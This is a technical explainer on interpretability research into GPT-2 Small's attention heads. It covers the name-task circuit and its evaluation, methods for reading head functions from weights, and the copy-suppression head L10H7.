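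Four heads had a significant effect through the values. Two of them, L0H1 and L3H0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads. The other two, L5H5 and L6H9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", which is the pattern of an induction head. All four are among the top scorers on the random-token tests described earlier. In those tests, L5H5 and L6H9 are also among the 20 heads that most raise the logit of the correct next token, so they pass the copying half of the induction test.

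Attention patterns and random tokens don't show what these four heads contribute to the task. To find out, Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with their outputs from sentences with an altered position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. With sentences that had a different repeated name in the same places, the reduction was less than 8% as large. So these earlier heads supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads presumably read the token signal directly from the second "John", since they attend to it.

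An induction head needs an earlier head to mark "went" as the word that followed "John". The researchers therefore patched paths to the induction heads' keys at "went", and the paths from L2H2 and L4H11 had the largest effects. Both heads attend mainly to the previous token, on these sentences and on random ones, so the researchers classified them as the circuit's previous-token heads. Patching paths to the induction heads' queries had no significant effect. The pointer-arithmetic mechanism that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2 works through the queries, so it doesn't seem to matter much here.

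Three more heads are in the circuit because they affect the S-inhibition heads' keys. L0H10 attends from the second "John" to the first, but also noticeably to words in between. L5H9 attends to "went" and to words before the first "John". L5H8 gives "went" less than 0.1 of its attention, though that is more than it gives any other word except the first in the sentence. Wang and colleagues called L0H10 a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head and the other two "fuzzy" induction heads, and suggested that they amplify the position signal.

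These three heads show most clearly how sorting by causal role differs from sorting by attention. Yamagiwa and colleagues dropped all three because of their random-token scores, while the search through the name task didn't pick out L0H5, the top duplicate-token scorer. Wang and colleagues found that, on web text, L0H10 usually attends to the current token, but attends to an earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name. The name task needs this behavior, which a test on random tokens would hardly ever show.

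### The seven classes and their members

The table gives the published membership of each class, using the words of the example sentence to show where each class acts.

| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Part in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" → first "John" | Marks "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" → first "John" | Signals where the name first occurred |
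| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" → "went" | Signals the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" → second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" → "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" → names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
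| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final "to" → names, in varying ways | Takes over when the name movers are ablated |

Unlike the other classes, the last is named for what its heads do in a damaged model, and they emerged only after Wang and colleagues had ablated all three name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behave like weaker name movers. Of the rest, L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both, L11H2 attends more to the first "John", and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. The researchers kept heads whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they described as arbitrary.

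Later papers give slightly different lists. Yamagiwa and colleagues, who worked from the 2023 conference version, list a third previous-token head, L2H9, and have L11H3 instead of L9H0 among the backups. Erramilli keeps L9H0. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, count 18 heads in six groups, which matches the table without the backups. These differences don't affect the name movers, the negative name movers or the S-inhibition heads, on which the account mainly depends.

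Only six of the 26 heads are on the lists of previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads that Yamagiwa and colleagues compiled from random-token scores. No standard attention score would have identified the S-inhibition heads, because their function is to change where other heads attend. Vig and Belinkov based their descriptions of L10H10, L11H2 and L11H10 on attention extremes, and those descriptions gave no indication of what the heads do in this task.

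### Testing the circuit as a whole

To check whether the labelled heads together explain the behaviour, Wang and colleagues treated the 26 heads, at their particular token positions, as a circuit $C$ within the model $M$. The circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. They defined $F(C)$ as the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside $C$. They tested the circuit against three criteria.

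**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the full model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The gap was 0.46 and the full model scored 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

A small gap is weak evidence by itself, because a circuit can match the model's output while omitting heads that the model uses. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. Its gap was only 0.1, a closer match than the full circuit gave with twice as many heads. This is because leaving out the backup heads has little effect while the name movers work, and leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference.

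**Completeness** addresses this problem. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits for a task and either one is enough. A researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score, but ablating that one would leave the model working and the researcher's circuit dead. The test therefore removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model, and compares the results:

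$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A complete circuit has a small score for every $K$. There are too many sets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled. With random sets and with whole classes, the scores for the full circuit were small, and here it did much better than the 13-head version. They then searched for bad cases greedily, drawing ten random heads at each step and removing the one that widened the gap most. This search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. (That this equals the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.)

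One of the sets combined L9H9, L9H6, L5H8, L5H5 and L2H2, which come from three classes. Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret such mixtures, so they knew the circuit was incomplete but not what was missing. The greedy search found similarly large scores for the 13-head circuit. The 26-head circuit is therefore no better than the 13-head one under the worst damage, though it is better under ordinary damage.

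**Minimality** requires every member to matter. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a real difference:

$$\text{minimality}(v, K) = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Removing all four S-inhibition heads leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0.24. Restoring only L8H10 brings it to 1.01, and restoring only L7H3 brings it to 0.43. Every head met the passing score of 1% of the original logit difference, but some did so narrowly. L9H0 and L11H9 each changed the logit difference by about 0.04.

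The test ignores the direction of the change, which matters for at least one label. With L9H9 and L10H0 already removed, removing L9H6 as well raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. L9H6 passed the test, even though its label implies that removing it should lower the difference.

### How much the 87% depends on the method

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test with small changes that another researcher might reasonably have made. They measured the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. A score above 100% means the circuit separates the names more strongly than the full model, and a score below 0% means it gives the wrong name the higher logit. Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100% depending on the method.

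The largest issue is what to ablate. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the circuit, at the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%. They found this worrying because this version of the test fits the original hypothesis best. Other changes lowered the score, such as ablating at every position or replacing a head's output with its value on one control sentence rather than an average over many.

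The method of averaging also affected the result. The original figure divides the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging the percentages gives a substantially higher number. The middle half of the sentence scores spans as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. Those outliers probably occur because the model's own logit difference, the divisor, is close to zero. The spread of the middle half is harder to dismiss, and it implies that the circuit matches the model on average partly because overshoots and undershoots cancel out.

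These results make the 87% a less reliable measure of how much of the mechanism Wang and colleagues had found. They cast less doubt on the labels, because the copy scores, the patched queries and the signal experiments don't depend on the faithfulness score. But Miller and colleagues point out that a different ablation method could have led to a different set of connections.

Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to explain how the model selects the right name, not how it predicts that a name comes next. A researcher who wanted to include that step would use zero ablation, and would probably need more components.

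The account also leaves out the MLPs. Wang and colleagues left them running in all the tests of the circuit because only heads move information between positions. Ablating the first layer's MLP alone made the model prefer the wrong name. Ablating any other single MLP did little, but ablating all eleven of the others together brought the logit difference to −1.1. The model therefore also needs the MLPs to process the names and signals that the heads move, but the study did not examine how they do this.

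### Checks the study left out

The evidence for the labels is weaker for heads further from the output. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues measured a direct effect on the logits, an attention pattern and a copy score. For the S-inhibition heads, they measured the effect on other heads and partly explained the signals involved, but they couldn't explain why these heads attend to the second "John". They named the duplicate-token and induction heads for their attention patterns and supported those labels with tests on random tokens.

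The label "induction head" also fits awkwardly here. An induction head normally predicts that a sequence will repeat, so at the second "John" it would raise the logit of "went", the word after the first "John". In this task, the S-inhibition heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John", and the prediction of "went" doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues noted that this function differs from the one in the original definition, but did not investigate how it works. "Induction" describes how these heads find the position, but in this task they play a part closer to that of the duplicate-token heads.

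Haklay and colleagues tried to check the roles by having an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's language model, rediscover them independently. They gave the agent the list of heads in a published circuit and 20 prompts from the task, and asked it to describe what each head does. The agent could look at attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts. Across six published circuits, including this one, its descriptions often matched the human ones, but not consistently. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Haklay and colleagues found signs that the language model had memorised the published findings for at least one of the tasks.

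Some of the disagreements came from doubtful human labels. In Pythia-160M, a different model, earlier researchers had labeled L2H6 a previous-token head in the circuit for the same name task. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of general text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Wang and colleagues list the checks they skipped for lack of time, all of which concern the weights. For the duplicate-token heads, they wanted to multiply the QK matrix with the token embeddings to see whether it responds specifically when two tokens are the same. They also wanted to confirm that the OV matrix copies the position vectors these heads supposedly pass on. For the induction heads, they wanted to repeat Elhage and colleagues' analysis of a toy model, which tests from the weights alone whether a head copies tokens and whether an earlier head supplies its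 keys.

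## Reading a head's function from its weights

The checks that Wang and colleagues skipped all use a head's weights. The weights don't depend on the input, so a researcher can multiply them out and see what a head would do with any token, without guessing which prompts bring out the behaviour. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) gives three reasons to prefer this to running the model. A head may behave differently on different inputs, so any choice of prompts can miss some of its functions. Finding them all might require running the model on its whole training corpus, which takes a lot of compute, and the corpus is sometimes unavailable. The inputs on which a head is most active can also mislead researchers about its function, as they did with L10H10 in Vig and Belinkov's survey.

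### A table from tokens to logits

The individual numbers in the OV matrix $W_{OV}$ mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues made the matrix readable by putting the token embeddings $W_E$ in front of it and the unembedding $W_U$ behind it:

$$M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

$M$ has one column for each token the head could attend to and one row for each candidate next token. Each entry is how much full attention to the column's token raises the logit of the row's token, leaving out layer norms and biases. For GPT-2 Small, $M$ has 50,257 rows and columns, or about 2.5 billion entries. The QK circuit gives a second matrix of the same size, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, which shows how strongly each current token matches each earlier one.

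Such tables can reveal behaviour that few people would think to test. In a one-layer toy model, a head that attends back to "keep" can help complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its output depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the logit of "bay" after "in" and of "mind" after "at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the tables' largest entries.

The tables describe GPT-2 Small's heads less directly, because heads after the first layer don't receive raw embeddings. The copy score that Wang and colleagues used on the name movers is in effect based on a small part of $M$, with the first layer's MLP applied to each embedding beforehand.

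Elhage and colleagues summarised $M$ by its eigenvalues. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if $Mv = \lambda v$. If $\lambda$ is a positive real number, attending to the combination of tokens in $v$ raises the logits of that same combination, which is a form of copying. The combination could be a set of plural words or the different spellings of one word. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones, but in the one-layer toy model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. The eigenvalues take little compute to find because $M$ has rank at most 64, so its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the 64 by 64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$.

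Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token, as an invented vocabulary of two tokens shows:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the head passes the test. But attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The eigenvalues always have the same sum as the diagonal entries, here 3, so a head that passes does raise the attended token's logit on average. Elhage and colleagues treat the test as strong evidence of copying, not proof. They also doubt that copying has one right definition, since some heads in slightly larger models copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words rather than the words themselves.

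### Scoring a head for a chosen relation

Copying relates a token to itself, but the same table can be used to test other relations. Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS (short for "Mapping Attention head ParameterS"), starts from a list of token pairs that express a relation $R$, such as Bulgaria and Sofia for "country to capital". A head's score is the share of pairs $(s,t)$ for which $t$ is among the $k$ tokens whose logits rise most when the head attends to $s$:

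$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top}_k(s)\,\right]$$

Here $D_R$ is the list of pairs, and the term in the sum is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. For the GPT-2 models, $k$ is 1 for copying and 10 for most other relations. A head counts as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%. For name copying, the name's own logit must be the highest for at least 20 of the 132 names. Reversing the sign of $M$ tests for suppression instead.

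Random matrices rarely reach this threshold, even though it looks low. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, Elhelo and Geva found that 250 of the 1,200 heads implemented at least one relation, compared with 5 of 1,200 random matrices with the same average and spread of weights.

In GPT-2 Small, MAPS classed all three name movers as name copiers and both negative name movers as name suppressors. Wang and colleagues had already obtained the same result for these five heads with a very similar calculation, so the agreement mainly confirms that the method works. The new result is that, across all 144 heads, MAPS found 21 more name copiers, including six of the eight backup name movers. (The MAPS paper's main text gives 25, but the detailed comparison in its appendix gives 21.) So about one head in six would copy a name if it attended to one, whereas Wang and colleagues called only three heads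 name movers.

That leaves 15 name copiers outside the published circuit. Elhelo and Geva tested whether MAPS had scored these heads too high or whether the heads were just little used in the name task. They ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by each name, made each head attend only to the name, and counted how often the head's output raised that name's logit the most. Across these heads, the counts correlated at 0.94 with the scores from the weights. This is good evidence that the heads' OV circuits copy names, but it doesn't show how often the heads attend to names, because Elhelo and Geva fixed the attention.

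L8H11's name-copying score, computed from its weights, is 0.88. When Elhelo and Geva let the head attend freely, it scored only 0.23 on a sentence about a document, but 0.92 on a prompt that lists names and repeats each one after an arrow. The OV circuit is the same in both cases, and the context determines whether the head applies it to the name.

Experiments on GPT-2 XL, rather than GPT-2 Small, provide causal evidence. Elhelo and Geva zero-ablated the 133 heads with the highest name-copying scores, and accuracy on a name-copying task fell from 76% to zero. Ablating the same number of random heads reduced it only to 65%. Ablating the name-copying heads also lowered accuracy on an unrelated control task, from 71% to 60%.

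MAPS leaves out the QK circuit and the bias terms. It can only detect functions that can be expressed as pairs of tokens, so it can't describe a head that passes on a position, as the duplicate-token heads do in the name task. It also finds fewer functions in early layers, perhaps because the model doesn't yet represent its output vocabulary there.

A fixed list of relations can miss what a head mainly does, so Elhelo and Geva also tried an open-ended version on GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. For each head, they took the 30 tokens whose vectors it lengthens most, listed the top five outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of heads. For instance, L26H2 in GPT-2 XL maps words such as "lightsaber" to other words from science fiction and fantasy. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern existed in 80% of sampled cases. In most of the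 other cases, GPT-4o described a pattern that the judges couldn't see, so 62% is probably somewhat too high.

### Matching what one head writes to what another reads

The S-inhibition heads matter because of their effect on other heads, which a table of tokens and logits doesn't show. Elhage and colleagues introduced a composition score that estimates from the weights how strongly an earlier head affects a later head's queries, keys or values (Q-, K- and V-composition):

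$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

$W$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. $R$ is the later head's $W_{QK}^\top$ for queries, $W_{QK}$ for keys and $W_{OV}$ for values. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions the earlier head writes to, and it can't exceed 1.

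In a small invented example, the residual stream has three dimensions and the matrices are diagonal. The earlier head's matrix has the diagonal (3, 1, 0), so the head writes strongly in the first direction, weakly in the second and not at all in the third. The matrix's norm is $\sqrt{9+1} = \sqrt{10}$.

| Later head | Diagonal of $R$ | Diagonal of $RW$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 1) | (9, 0, 0) | 9/10 = 0.90 |
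| B | (1, 3, 0) | (3, 3, 0) | √18/10 ≈ 0.42 |
| D | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Head A reads only one of the two directions that the earlier head uses, but it has the highest score because that direction carries most of the earlier head's output and A amplifies it. Head B reads both directions but amplifies the weaker one.

*Talking Heads* (2024) built on this score to show that GPT-2 Small passes information from early layers to later ones through low-dimensional subspaces.

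### A map of all the head pairs

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), Richard Wang computed the composition score for every possible connection in GPT-2 Small, including connections to and from individual MLP neurons. (Richard Wang was not on the team that studied the name task.) Each of the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers has three channels, giving 28,512 candidate links between heads.

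If the directions were random, the average of $C^2$ would be 1/768, so a typical $C$ would be about 0.036. In the trained model, 55% of pairs for keys are at least two standard deviations above this level and 34% are at least two below. For values, the corresponding figures are 25% and 65%, which fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that virtual attention heads contributed little in their toy model.

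So many pairs differ from chance that a comparison with random directions would select nearly half of all candidates. Wang instead compared each link with others in the same channel that span the same number of layers, and kept only the outliers, using a procedure meant to limit false discoveries to 5%. This left 1,051 links, or 3.7% of the candidates. A standard algorithm for finding densely connected groups then divided the linked heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight layers.

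One community of 30 heads contains two of the three name movers and all five induction heads that Wang identified from their behaviour. L4H11, the strongest previous-token head, has the highest key score of any earlier head for each of those induction heads. The induction mechanism requires this connection, and the calculation recovered it without running the model on any text.

To test whether the community matters for behaviour, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Copying from context makes the second half much easier to predict, so Wang measured copying by the drop in average loss from the first half to the second. To intervene, Wang replaced each head's attention-weighted value with its average over a corpus.

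| Heads ablated | Share of in-context copying lost |
|---|---|
| The 30-head community | 94.7% |
| The five induction heads alone | 60.8% |
| Random sets with the same number of heads per layer (median of five) | 1.9% |

The community therefore contains most of what the model needs for this kind of copying. Wang concludes that the other 25 heads have little effect individually but provide redundancy that a search for single heads misses. The random sets show that the number of ablated heads doesn't explain the loss, but ablating the five induction heads plus 25 random ones would test this claim better. Some of the extra heads may also be weaker induction heads. Two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, were among the ten highest scorers on the earlier induction test, and at least one of them must belong to the community.

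Wang also combined the weights of all the heads to find directions in the residual stream that many of them share, and picked the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information. Deleting these two of the 768 dimensions removed 92.3% of the copying, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. The model clearly uses the two directions for more than induction, since deleting them also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats. On average (a geometric mean), the model gave the correct next token about a fifth of its former probability.

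### Strength against overlap

Yamagiwa and colleagues object to the composition score for the reason that the small example illustrates. A few strong directions can dominate it, so that head A gets twice the score of head B while sharing fewer directions with the earlier head. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength. It compares the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head's $W_O$ writes to with the one that the later head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ reads from. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{64}$ are the angles between the two subspaces, starting with the closest pair of directions, then

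$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The projection kernel is 64 for identical subspaces, 0 for subspaces at right angles, and about 5.3 on average for random ones. In the small example, head A shares one direction with the earlier head and head B shares two, so their projection kernels are 1 and 2. The composition score gives the opposite order.

Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, the two measures give similar rankings, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are only between −0.25 and 0.19. This disagreement is serious because researchers examine the top pairs.

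Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well the projection kernel and the composition score pick out heads with known labels. They ranked all pairs of heads by each measure and calculated the average precision, which is high when labelled heads come near the top. The projection kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. Labelled heads make up a quarter of the model, so a random ranking should score roughly 0.25, barely below the composition score. The projection kernel's 20 strongest query links include those from the S-inhibition head L8H10 to the name mover L9H6 and to two backup name movers, a route that Wang and colleagues had needed path patching to find.

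The test favours measures that find heads from the name task, since most of the labels come from it. Yamagiwa and colleagues accept that the composition score may capture other relationships. For values, two older similarity measures also did better than the projection kernel. Even the 30 strongest links in each channel leave out some known connections, such as the ones from the duplicate-token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads.

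Wang argues that the projection kernel discards useful information, because the strength of a direction determines how much of a signal gets through. The choice of measure affects at least one of Wang's conclusions. The selected links in the communication map span a median of five layers, compared with four for all possible pairs, which Wang takes as evidence of long-range communication. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that the composition score favours distant pairs, but they regard this as a drawback because it obscures the flow from layer to layer. Wang compares links that span the same number of layers, which should remove some of this bias but doesn't show that the model uses the long links. The connection from L4H11 to the induction heads is better supported, since it stands out on both measures.

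L4H7, a head that had no label, also stood out under the projection kernel. It shares unusually many directions with earlier heads' outputs and with later heads' inputs, as a relay would. To find out what L4H7 does, Yamagiwa and colleagues had to run the model and examine the head's attention. They found that it mostly attends to the current token, which makes it an "identity head". Its purpose remains unclear, because the residual stream already carries information forward at each position without a head.

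### Symmetry in the QK matrix

The methods so far mostly concern what heads write. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, asked whether the QK matrix alone reveals a head's type. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$W_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^\top\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{QK} - W_{QK}^\top\right)$$

The symmetric part gives two vectors the same score whichever one is the query, so it suits a head that looks for similar content. The antisymmetric part gives a score that changes sign when the two vectors swap roles, so it can express a direction, such as "the token before this one". Li measured how directional each head is by dividing the norm of the antisymmetric part by the norm of the whole matrix. This ratio is about 0.71 for a random matrix, and 140 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads differ clearly from what random directions would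 give.

Before the analysis, Li registered a prediction that induction heads would be directional, since they attend to the token *after* a match. Instead, across the 144 heads, directionality correlated negatively with the induction score (−0.50) and the duplicate-token score (−0.59). It correlated positively with the previous-token score (+0.47).

The two-head mechanism explains the failure. The previous-token head has already handled the one-position shift, so the induction head only has to match a token with a copy of itself, which is a symmetric operation. Li recorded this alternative in the analysis plan before computing the correlations, so it isn't purely post hoc. It also passed a direct check, in which L4H11 had the highest key composition score for L5H1 and L5H5 among 60 earlier heads, and for L6H9 among 72.

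These correlations describe broad tendencies and are a poor guide to individual heads. For example, L4H11 is the clearest previous-token head in the model, but it is less directional than about 78% of heads on a related measure based on complex eigenvalues. Li's explanation is that GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, so a head can find the previous token by matching neighbouring position vectors, which is closer to matching content.

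Li also removed either the symmetric or the antisymmetric part of the matrix from one head at a time. The resulting increases in loss on ordinary text, summed over all heads, were 6.7 times as large for the symmetric part. On a test of induction, however, removing the antisymmetric part of L5H1 raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77. The same change to L5H5 or L6H9 added only about 0.03, although all three are induction heads with nearly equal attention scores. None of Li's spectral measures predicted which heads depend on their antisymmetric part.

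### Possible connections and actual use

A strong link in the weights means that one head can read what another writes, but how much passes between them depends on the text. If the earlier head puts its attention on the first token and moves almost nothing, the later head receives almost nothing from it, even if their composition score is high. Wang therefore describes the map as showing which connections the weights permit, not how much a given text uses them.

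There is some evidence that strong links are active in ordinary text, though it comes from MLP neurons rather than attention heads. When one neuron's output weights closely aligned with another's input weights, their activity had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The links are therefore unlikely to be leftovers of training, but the correlation doesn't establish that one neuron influences the other.

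A weak link can also mislead. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have no weight for some function because another head already attends to the same token and performs it. Scores for pairs of heads also leave out routes that pass through MLPs, and they don't show at which token a connection operates. For example, the weights show that the S-inhibition heads connect to the name movers, but not that they act on them at the final "to".

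Only one of the five communities in Wang's map, the one with the induction heads, has passed a behavioural test. Wang chose it for the test because its function was already known. The other four have so far been identified only from the weights.

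## One head explained across ordinary text

L10H7 has appeared twice so far. In the name task, it attends to names and lowers their logits, which is why Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover. On repeated random tokens, it often attends where an induction head would, with a score of 0.367. Neither test shows what the head does in ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) argues that L10H7 has one main role across the whole training distribution, and that each narrow test showed only part of it. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context, the head lowers that token's logit. The paper calls this copy suppression.

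### Copy suppression in three steps

Take the prompt "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Components in earlier layers predict that "and" will be followed by "love", a word that is already in the prompt.
2. L10H7's query at "and" responds to this prediction, so the head attends back to "love".
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

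McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post accompanying the paper, that GPT-2 Small without L10H7 completes "All's fair in love and" with "love".

The same steps explain what L10H7 does in the name task. The name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. To check this, McDougall and colleagues replaced what L10H7 receives from the name movers with its value on control sentences that have three different names. L10H7's attention to "Mary" then exceeded its attention to the first "John" by only 0.08. For L11H10, the other negative name mover, the gap was 0.0006. Both heads therefore attend more to "Mary" because the name movers have predicted it.

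Copy suppression would also explain L10H7's induction score. By layer 10, the induction heads have predicted the next token of the repeated sequence. L10H7 then attends to the earlier occurrence of that token, as an induction head does, but lowers the token's logit. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 scored higher than any other head they compared, both on this "anti-induction" behaviour and on suppression in the name task.

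### The cases where the head matters most

McDougall and colleagues studied what L10H7 does in ordinary text using OpenWebText, a public replication of GPT-2's training data. They mean-ablated the head's effect on the output and sampled from the 5% of completions where that effect was greatest. These completions account for half of the amount by which L10H7 reduces the model's loss.

They also needed to know what the model was predicting just before L10H7. For this they used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there. A completion counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

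- One of the ten tokens that the model favoured most just before L10H7 already appeared in the context.
- That token was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most.
- That token was one of the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Of the sampled completions, 80% met all three conditions. In one, the model was about to predict a second "cocaine" after "cocaine and", but the text continued with "alcohol". In another, the model favoured repeating "Adobe" in a sentence about "easy-to-guess" passwords.

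These are the cases where L10H7 matters most, so they can't show what it does in the other 95% of cases. To find out, McDougall and colleagues examined the head's weights and then ablated it across all kinds of positions.

### The weights of L10H7

They first computed a table of how attending to each token changes every logit:

$$W_U W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

This is the table from the previous section, except that it represents each token by the output of the first layer's MLP, $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$, instead of its raw embedding. Later layers of GPT-2 Small seem to rely on that output to identify tokens. When McDougall and colleagues removed the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the model's loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

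If L10H7 suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten that the head would suppress most when attending to it. On OpenWebText, when L10H7 placed more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. The weights are therefore a good guide to the head's behaviour on real text.

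Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of", "the" and "their". This may be because a text that has used "the" once is no more likely than any other to use it again, so copying it in earlier layers would do little to improve predictions.

Suppression also extends to variants of a word. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but another token was suppressed more. In 90% of those cases, the other token was a close variant, such as "prison" for "prisons" or "wrapping" for "Wrap". McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may be a better description.

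The QK circuit determines whether the head attends to tokens that the model is predicting. A second table covers this:

$$W_U W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each row is a token the model might be predicting, and each column is a token that might appear in the context. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry is the one where the two tokens are the same.

A head that matched any token with itself might also pass this test without responding to predictions. This is because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a predicted "love" and an input "love" have the same vector. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the first MLP's output on both sides, which represents the current token instead of a predicted one. L10H7's matches became much weaker, which shows that it responds to what the model is about to output. L3H0, a duplicate-token head, matches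 better when the query represents the current token, so it responds to what the model has just read.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues removed everything L10H7 does *except* copy suppression, rather than removing the whole head and measuring the damage, as in an ordinary ablation. If copy suppression is the right description of the head, the model should behave almost as before.

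The head's output at position $i$ is the sum of the vectors $r_{ij} = A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$, one for each position $j$ it attends to. The ablation restricts this sum in two ways.

**The QK half** ranks the tokens in the context by how strongly the model predicts them at position $i$, according to the logit lens. It keeps the vectors from the top 5% and replaces the rest with their averages.

**The OV half** projects each vector onto the unembedding vector of the token it came from, and keeps the result only if it is negative:

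$$\tilde r_{ij} = \min(0,\; r_{ij} \cdot \hat u_j)\, \hat u_j$$

Here $\hat u_j$ is the unembedding vector of the token at position $j$, scaled to length 1. The remaining vector can only lower the logits of the attended token and of tokens with similar unembedding vectors.

At the "and" in "All's fair in love and", the model strongly predicts "love", so the ablation keeps the vector from "love", but only the part that lowers that prediction. It replaces the contributions of "fair" and the other words with their averages.

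To measure how much of the head's effect survives, McDougall and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's original probabilities $p$ with its probabilities $q$ after an ablation:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. They averaged it over OpenWebText for the copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) and for an ordinary mean ablation (MA) of the head's direct effect on the logits, and defined

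$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}}$$

For example, if removing L10H7 gave an average divergence of 0.010 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.0023 (both divergences are invented), copy suppression would explain 77% of the effect. The measured results follow.

| Part of the ablation | What the measure compares | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
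| OV half alone | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| QK half alone | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both halves | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both halves, in the 1% of completions where removing L10H7 changes the output most | KL divergence | 88.1% |
| Both halves | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both halves | Average size of the change in loss, up or down | 45% |

The QK half loses little, so almost all of L10H7's direct effect comes from tokens that the model is already predicting. Most of the unexplained effect comes from the OV half. When L10H7 attends to a predicted token, its output does more than suppress that token, and some of the rest probably affects the token's variants.

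### How to read the 76.9%

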